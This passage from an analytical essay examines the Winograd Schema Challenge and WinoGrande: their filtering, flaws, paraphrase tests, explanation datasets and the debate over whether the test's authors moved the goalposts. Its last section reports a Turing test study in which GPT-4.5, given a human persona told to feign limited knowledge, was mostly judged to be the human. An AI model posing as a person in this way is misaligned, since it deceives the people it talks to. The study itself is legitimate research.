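6. Go back to step 3 with the questions that are left. Stop when a round removes fewer than 500 or when fewer than 10,000 remain.

After more than 60 rounds, 12,282 questions were left. Sakaguchi and colleagues set aside 1,767 of them for testing and 1,267 for validation (checking a model during development). They released the removed questions as extra training material, which brought the collection to 43,972 questions.

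AfLite relies on the assumption that a linear classifier is too simple to reason about a sentence, so if it can predict the answer, the data must contain a pattern that reveals it. But the classifier's input is RoBERTa's embedding, which encodes the whole question and is produced after RoBERTa has been trained on the task. The classifier may therefore be picking up an answer that RoBERTa computed without a shortcut.

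It can be hard to tell a shortcut from common sense. In one removed pair, the first sentence says that William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones because "he" is weak, and the second changes "weak" to "strong." Sakaguchi and colleagues classed this as an artifact because the positive word goes with the better climber. But a person would get the same answer by knowing that climbing takes strength, which is the kind of knowledge Levesque wanted to test. Emami and colleagues add that a filter based on one model's embeddings may produce questions that are hard only for that model.

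### What the filter left behind

At first WinoGrande looked much harder than the original. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the test questions after training on the full training set, while panels of three people scored 94.0% by majority vote. The web-search program and Trinh and Le's combined models, which had both beaten chance on WSC273, scored about 50%. RoBERTa also scored 50% when it saw only the words around the blank, so simple word association no longer worked.

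It is less clear whether subtler artifacts survived. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, it did no better than chance. When they trained it on 10,234 questions picked at random from the full training set, most of which AfLite had removed, it scored 74.7%. The scores alone don't show why. The filtered questions may have been too hard to learn the task from, or RoBERTa may have learned patterns from the removed questions that still worked on the test, which would mean the filter had missed those patterns.

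Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that models of the time would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people. That estimate looks optimistic, because going from about 10,000 questions to 41,000 had added only 4.4 points, and the best model was still 15 points behind people. A better model later closed most of that gap. By 2021 UNICORN, a version of Google's T5 model trained on several common-sense datasets, had scored 91.2%.

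Kocijan and colleagues objected that many of the filtered questions were not Winograd schemas. In one, a doctor diagnosed Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is which of them had "terrible nerves". A program could answer this by word association. In another, the text mentions "round tables" and a "square tablecloth", and the question is whether the tables or the tablecloths were square. A third, about choosing a knife over a gun for a duel, is hard to follow.

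AfLite also broke up the pairs, often removing one twin and keeping the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the filtered questions had no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. The higher figure appears to be right, since Elazar and colleagues found twins for 568 of the 1,267 validation questions, which leaves 55% without one.

This is a serious flaw in a test meant to rule out shortcuts, because the 50% argument depends on the twins. The unpaired questions were also easier. Elazar and colleagues found that their RoBERTa model scored 71.5% on the paired validation questions and 78.3% on the full set, which implies about 84% on the unpaired ones. They suspected that artifacts caused the difference.

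### Paraphrases and later models

In *WINOWHAT*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could still answer WinoGrande questions after the questions were reworded. They rewrote the validation questions so that the blank came at the end. The trophy sentence, for example, might become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because of the size of the ___", with a further change to show whether that size was too large or too small. They had five language models suggest versions, chose the best by hand and corrected 433 of them. They also dropped 82 of the original questions, about 6% of the set, as faulty.

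Gevers and colleagues tested ten models, and all of them did worse on the paraphrases. LLaMA 2 70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 78% to 70%, and the smallest LLaMA 2 model fell from 69% to 58%. Scores fell on questions about physical, social, numerical, spatial and temporal knowledge alike. The researchers concluded that WinoGrande overestimates the models' ability to reason.

However, they had changed the scoring along with the wording. For the original questions they used partial scoring, which counts only the words after the candidate. In the paraphrases nothing important follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the candidates, which gives an advantage to common words. Gevers and colleagues think their method measures pronoun resolution more directly, but because both things changed at once, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the paraphrasing. Google's Gemma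 2 27B also had an oddly low score on the original questions. It got 66%, less than the smaller Gemma 2 9B, although Google had reported 83.7% for the larger model.

Memorisation does not seem to explain the drop. Gevers and colleagues found only 22 of the validation questions in RedPajama, and the LLaMA 1 models, which had trained on it, did not do significantly better on those 22, though a modest effect would have been easy to miss with so few questions. The Pythia models are better evidence, because their training text contained none of the validation questions and the larger ones still did clearly worse on the paraphrases. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) also found that only 1.1% of WinoGrande had leaked onto the web.

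Researchers have kept producing new variants. Gevers and colleagues list WSC+, a set of 3,026 sentences written by language models, and EvoGrad, which makes small changes to existing schemas. For another variant, in 2024, Han and colleagues chose candidates so that word association favours the wrong answer, and models did worse.

GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023 after seeing only a few examples, compared with 94% for people. But GPT-4 and the models in the WinoWhat experiment are now more than two years old and several generations behind the best, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would handle a paraphrased schema. The standard WinoGrande questions would also be a poor test of current models, because about 6% of the validation questions are faulty, which leaves little room above 90% to separate real differences in ability from luck.

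## Did the test's authors move the goalposts after it was passed?

The test's authors withdrew their claim about what a pass would show, but they did so openly, and most of their reasons don't depend on which programs passed. The accusation of moving the goalposts is stronger against what they proposed instead, because they recommended harder tests without saying what result would satisfy them.

Only two of the five researchers who declared the test defeated had helped to set it. Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis, Thomas Lukasiewicz, Gary Marcus and Leora Morgenstern wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which reached its final form in 2023. Davis and Morgenstern had worked on the 2012 paper, but Levesque, who invented the test, was not a co-author of the later one. Kocijan had built one of the programs that did well on the test, and Marcus was already a well-known critic of language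 models.

### The verdict

Kocijan and colleagues list three aims for the test: it should be easy for people and clearly a matter of common sense, it should be easy to grade, and it should measure commonsense reasoning adequately. They conclude that it met only the first two. They found this more sobering than the computer victories at chess and Go, because most people are bad at those games without being less intelligent, whereas nearly everyone can work out what a pronoun refers to.

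They draw four lessons, starting with a warning about proxy tasks. Nearly every test is a proxy because it checks only part of what the examiner cares about, which does little harm when that part is close to the whole. Resolving pronouns turned out to be a poor proxy for common sense. A person who knows that an object that doesn't fit in one container won't fit in a smaller one can use this to understand the trophy sentence, pack a bag or program a robot that loads boxes. A model fine-tuned on pronoun questions may be able to use it only to resolve pronouns.

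The second lesson is that a machine need not do a task the way people do. Davis and Morgenstern had assumed that a program would need the knowledge a human reader uses, such as what Charlie owes Bob for his college fees. They now call this assumption a mistake.

A test should also cover the full range of the ability it measures, and the schemas did not. They cover physical, spatial and social knowledge, but only one involves reasoning about what someone knows of another person's beliefs. None raises an ethical question, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save many, and hardly any require specialist knowledge, such as knitting or farming. Schemas were so hard to write that nobody could pick a topic and produce a set to cover it. Kocijan and colleagues admit that a language model that solves the existing schemas would quite possibly solve schemas on the missing topics too. The gaps therefore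 limit what we can conclude from a score, but they don't explain how the models achieved it.

A test that is easy to grade is often less conclusive. People can learn to do well on multiple-choice exams without mastering the subject, and the Winograd Schema Challenge was a multiple-choice exam with two options per question.

### The case against the authors

Levesque and colleagues had said in advance what a pass would mean. A program would need near-human accuracy on hidden schemas, and even to beat chance it would have to "figure out what is going on". They thought it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of "feared" and "advocated" could make a program switch its answer from the councillors to the demonstrators. They did not restrict the methods a program could use. After programs passed, two of the three authors denied that this showed what they had said it would.

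The usual reasons for discounting the result, public test questions and practice on pronoun questions, don't fully explain it. WSC273 was public, but the test questions in WNLI, the version that asks about entailment, came from unreleased schemas, and T5 came close to the human score on them. Some of those questions had no twin, though, so they were not quite the test that Levesque had designed. Without practice on pronoun questions, GPT-3 did nearly as well as RoBERTa, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that showing it one or several examples raised its score by less than two points.

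The 2012 paper's reply to the philosopher John Searle makes the charge more serious. Searle had argued that a system could produce all the right answers without understanding anything. Levesque and colleagues called this argument vacuous, because such a system would probably be too big to fit in the universe. GPT-3 fitted in a data centre, so by that reasoning a program of its size that answered the schemas should have understood them. The later lesson about methods is much closer to Searle's position, and a critic can fairly ask why the authors accepted the possibility only after several programs had passed.

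The timing also looks awkward, because in April 2020, five months after RoBERTa reached 90.1%, Kocijan and the same four colleagues published a review that still described the schemas as "in principle requiring a deep understanding" of the text. But that sentence is about how the schemas were designed, so it is weak evidence of what the five researchers thought about RoBERTa at the time.

### The warnings they had ignored

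Other people had made the same objections years earlier, which is the best evidence that the authors did not invent them to avoid conceding defeat. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis on 5 February 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding untouched. He thought Winograd's sentence was a great example, but only one type among thousands. Two months later, Ed Hovy, who works on language processing, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. When Morgenstern presented the 2012 paper at a conference, Craig Boutilier asked whether passing this one test would really convince the authors that a system was intelligent. Dan Weld predicted in 2015 that researchers would learn to game any narrow test.

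Kocijan and colleagues publish these warnings themselves and say that all of them turned out to be correct, which is generous to the critics. Hofstadter expected engineers to build tricks for one narrow kind of question. That is a fair description of fine-tuning RoBERTa on 40,000 pronoun questions, but not of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict text of every kind and which could answer the schemas as a by-product. Hovy's prediction came true in a sense, since Kocijan was a graduate student when he fine-tuned BERT. The paper says that his system came close to human performance, but its 72.5% on WSC273 was about 20 points short.

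The warnings also show that the objections were reasonable before anyone passed the test. But they don't show that the authors were consistent, because the authors heard them at the time and made their original claim anyway.

### What exactly they took back

The weaker of the 2012 paper's two claims was that a program that passes the test behaves in a way that would show thinking in a person. That claim survives, since nobody in 2023 denied that people think when they answer these questions.

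The authors gave up the assumption that a program needs commonsense knowledge to get the answers right, which had made the weaker claim interesting. They also gave up the hope that a program with this knowledge would have much more besides. The 2023 paper lists among its failed predictions that a system that passed could act intelligently in the way Turing had described. That is a stronger claim than the 2012 paper made, since it called its test "certainly less demanding" than the conversation about sonnets that Turing imagined.

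Kocijan and colleagues argue for giving up the assumption on the grounds that programs passed the test and still lacked common sense, so the test can't measure it. This argument is valid, but it needs separate evidence that those same programs lacked common sense. Some of their evidence concerns speech transcription that turns sense into gibberish, vision systems that see impossible shapes, and clumsy robots, none of which had taken the test. They also cite nonsensical answers from large language models, but they conclude only that there is little evidence that such models reason with common sense "consistently well". A model could have a good deal of common sense and still apply it unreliably.

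The argument is stronger for RoBERTa than for GPT-3. RoBERTa had been fine-tuned on pronoun questions and had shown little ability to use the same knowledge on other tasks. GPT-3 had no such training, so Elazar and colleagues' objection to fine-tuning doesn't apply to it.

Someone who didn't know the scores could have found most of these faults, which is one way to tell a correction from an excuse. Anyone reading the collection in 2012 could have seen that it had nothing on ethics and almost nothing on farming. In 2018, when the best score on WSC273 was still below 64%, Trichelair and colleagues identified the sentences that can be solved by word association. Scoring twin sentences together, or deleting the candidates to see whether a model can still answer, is a fair check on any program. But the charge of moving the goalposts has some force against the claim that resolving pronouns doesn't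 require common sense, because that claim rests on a judgment that programs which had already passed the test lacked common sense.

### Would explanations have been a better test?

In 2013 several researchers, including Charles Ortiz, who later helped to run the 2016 contest, suggested that programs should have to explain their answers. The organisers decided against this because they had no clear way to grade an explanation. Kocijan and colleagues think the omission may have hastened the test's defeat, but they add that if the test had required explanations, they would probably now be writing about how hard it was to grade them. Two later collections of questions suggest that explanations are indeed hard to grade.

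In *WinoWhy*, Zhang, Zhao and Song (2020) had online workers explain the answers to all 273 sentences. For each sentence, the researchers added reasons that people had given for the other sentence in its pair, which were mostly wrong for this one, and reasons that GPT-2 had generated. For "The fish ate the worm. It was hungry", a good reason for choosing the fish is that hungry things tend to eat. One reason GPT-2 generated was that "the worm" is a common name for a variety of fish. Five people voted on each reason, and the researchers kept the 2,865 on which at least four agreed.

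The best model, RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande, got 87.6% of the schemas right but correctly classified reasons as good or bad only 58.2% of the time. Labeling every reason bad would have been right 55.7% of the time. Training models on the reasons raised the best score for classifying them to 77.8%.

Zhang and colleagues used a crude method, so their result doesn't establish that RoBERTa could not identify the reasons for its correct answers. They attached each reason to its question, had the model compute the probability of the resulting text, and accepted the reason if the probability was above a cutoff. The probability of a text depends heavily on its length and on whether it contains rare words, a problem Trinh and Le had also met when they scored whole sentences. A good reason in unusual words could easily score below a bad one in common words.

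The human votes were also unreliable. *WINOLOGIC* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2021) points out three reasons that voters had accepted for why "it" is the trophy in "because it is too large". One was that the suitcase is too large, which contradicts the answer. Another was "it is a game". The third repeated that the trophy doesn't fit.

He and his colleagues replaced the workers' reasons with knowledge written in formal logic. For each schema, they wrote down the situation and a general fact, such as that lifting someone requires strength, and used a theorem prover to check that the right answer followed. Then they translated the fact into English and made a false version by changing a few words. For the schema about the man who couldn't lift his son, the true sentence was that a person who is "not strong enough" can't lift another person, and the false version replaced "not strong enough"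 with "way too strong". Six students agreed with the intended labels about 94% of the time, and no model scored above 58%.

These questions are much cleaner, but the low scores are still hard to interpret. In the method that worked best, He and colleagues gave the model the sentence, the right answer and the piece of knowledge, and compared the probability of this text with that of a version in which the two candidates were swapped. If the version with the right answer was more probable, they counted the model as accepting the knowledge. So when the knowledge was true, the model only had to favor the right answer to the schema, with a helpful hint attached. The 14 models did this only 52% to 56% of the time on average, depending on how the hint was worded. Models of the same 14 kinds had averaged about 65% in Zhang and colleagues' tests on the schemas without a hint. A true hint should not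 make a schema harder, so the wording of the task must have lowered the scores, and some of the failures probably had nothing to do with common sense.

Neither collection tested Ortiz's suggestion, because the models only had to recognise an explanation, not produce one. Both date from the time of BERT and GPT-2. Today's chatbots will explain any answer on request, so the suggestion is now practical. Someone still has to grade the explanations, though, and a good explanation may not describe how the model got its answer.

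### The tests they preferred

Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any large set of short questions of one type can test common sense, because developers can always collect similar questions and train systems on them. They suggest three alternatives: having a system read a long document and answer questions in its own words, giving it a new task with verbal instructions, or questioning it interactively to see how deep its understanding goes. Of the 48 tasks labelled "common sense" in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, only one allowed free-form answers. They also advise asking about concrete events, such as someone knocking a pot off a counter, because AI systems of the time had more trouble with these than with abstractions.

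The paper sets no pass mark for any of these and doesn't say what a pass would show. It also says that the abilities of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, "even if consistent", do not prove that artificially intelligent agents exist. The authors had good reason to be careful, since their last commitment of this kind had gone wrong. But unless they commit to a result in advance, they can reject any result afterwards, and a critic who suspects that they always will cannot prove it.

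The Remote Labor Index comes closest to their suggestion about new tasks. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often reviewers judge the work at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about sixteen times as high. In tests before its release, the model also designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

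Other assessments are more mixed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, was more favourable and called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI (artificial general intelligence) or "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. "Jagged" means the model is excellent at some things and surprisingly poor at others.

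It is hard to finish a client's project to a professional standard without understanding what the client wants and a fair amount about the world. But a model can fail for lack of a specialist skill, and most people would fail many of these projects too, despite having plenty of common sense. The 41.3% success rate is therefore good evidence that current models have a lot of everyday understanding, while the 58.7% failure rate is weak evidence that they lack it. The complaint that language models often produce nonsense was fair when the authors made it, but is now a poor description of the best models.

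### The original test lasted longer

Turing's original test also used interactive questioning, and programs have now passed that test too. Jones and Bergen ran their experiment on 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. The students picked GPT-4.5 with its persona over the real person in 69% of its games, and the online workers did so in 76%. Across both groups, participants picked Meta's LLaMA 3.1 with the same persona in 56% of its games. Jones and Bergen describe these results as the first evidence that any system passes the standard Turing test.

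The Winograd Schema Challenge was therefore beaten more than five years before the Turing test. That doesn't make the Turing test a better measure of understanding, because few interrogators used it to measure understanding. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. GPT-4.5 was even told in its persona instructions that it did not have "expansive world knowledge". Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is, and only indirectly how intelligent it is. The Turing test lasted longer partly because it requires a system to pretend to be a person, a requirement Levesque had wanted to remove.
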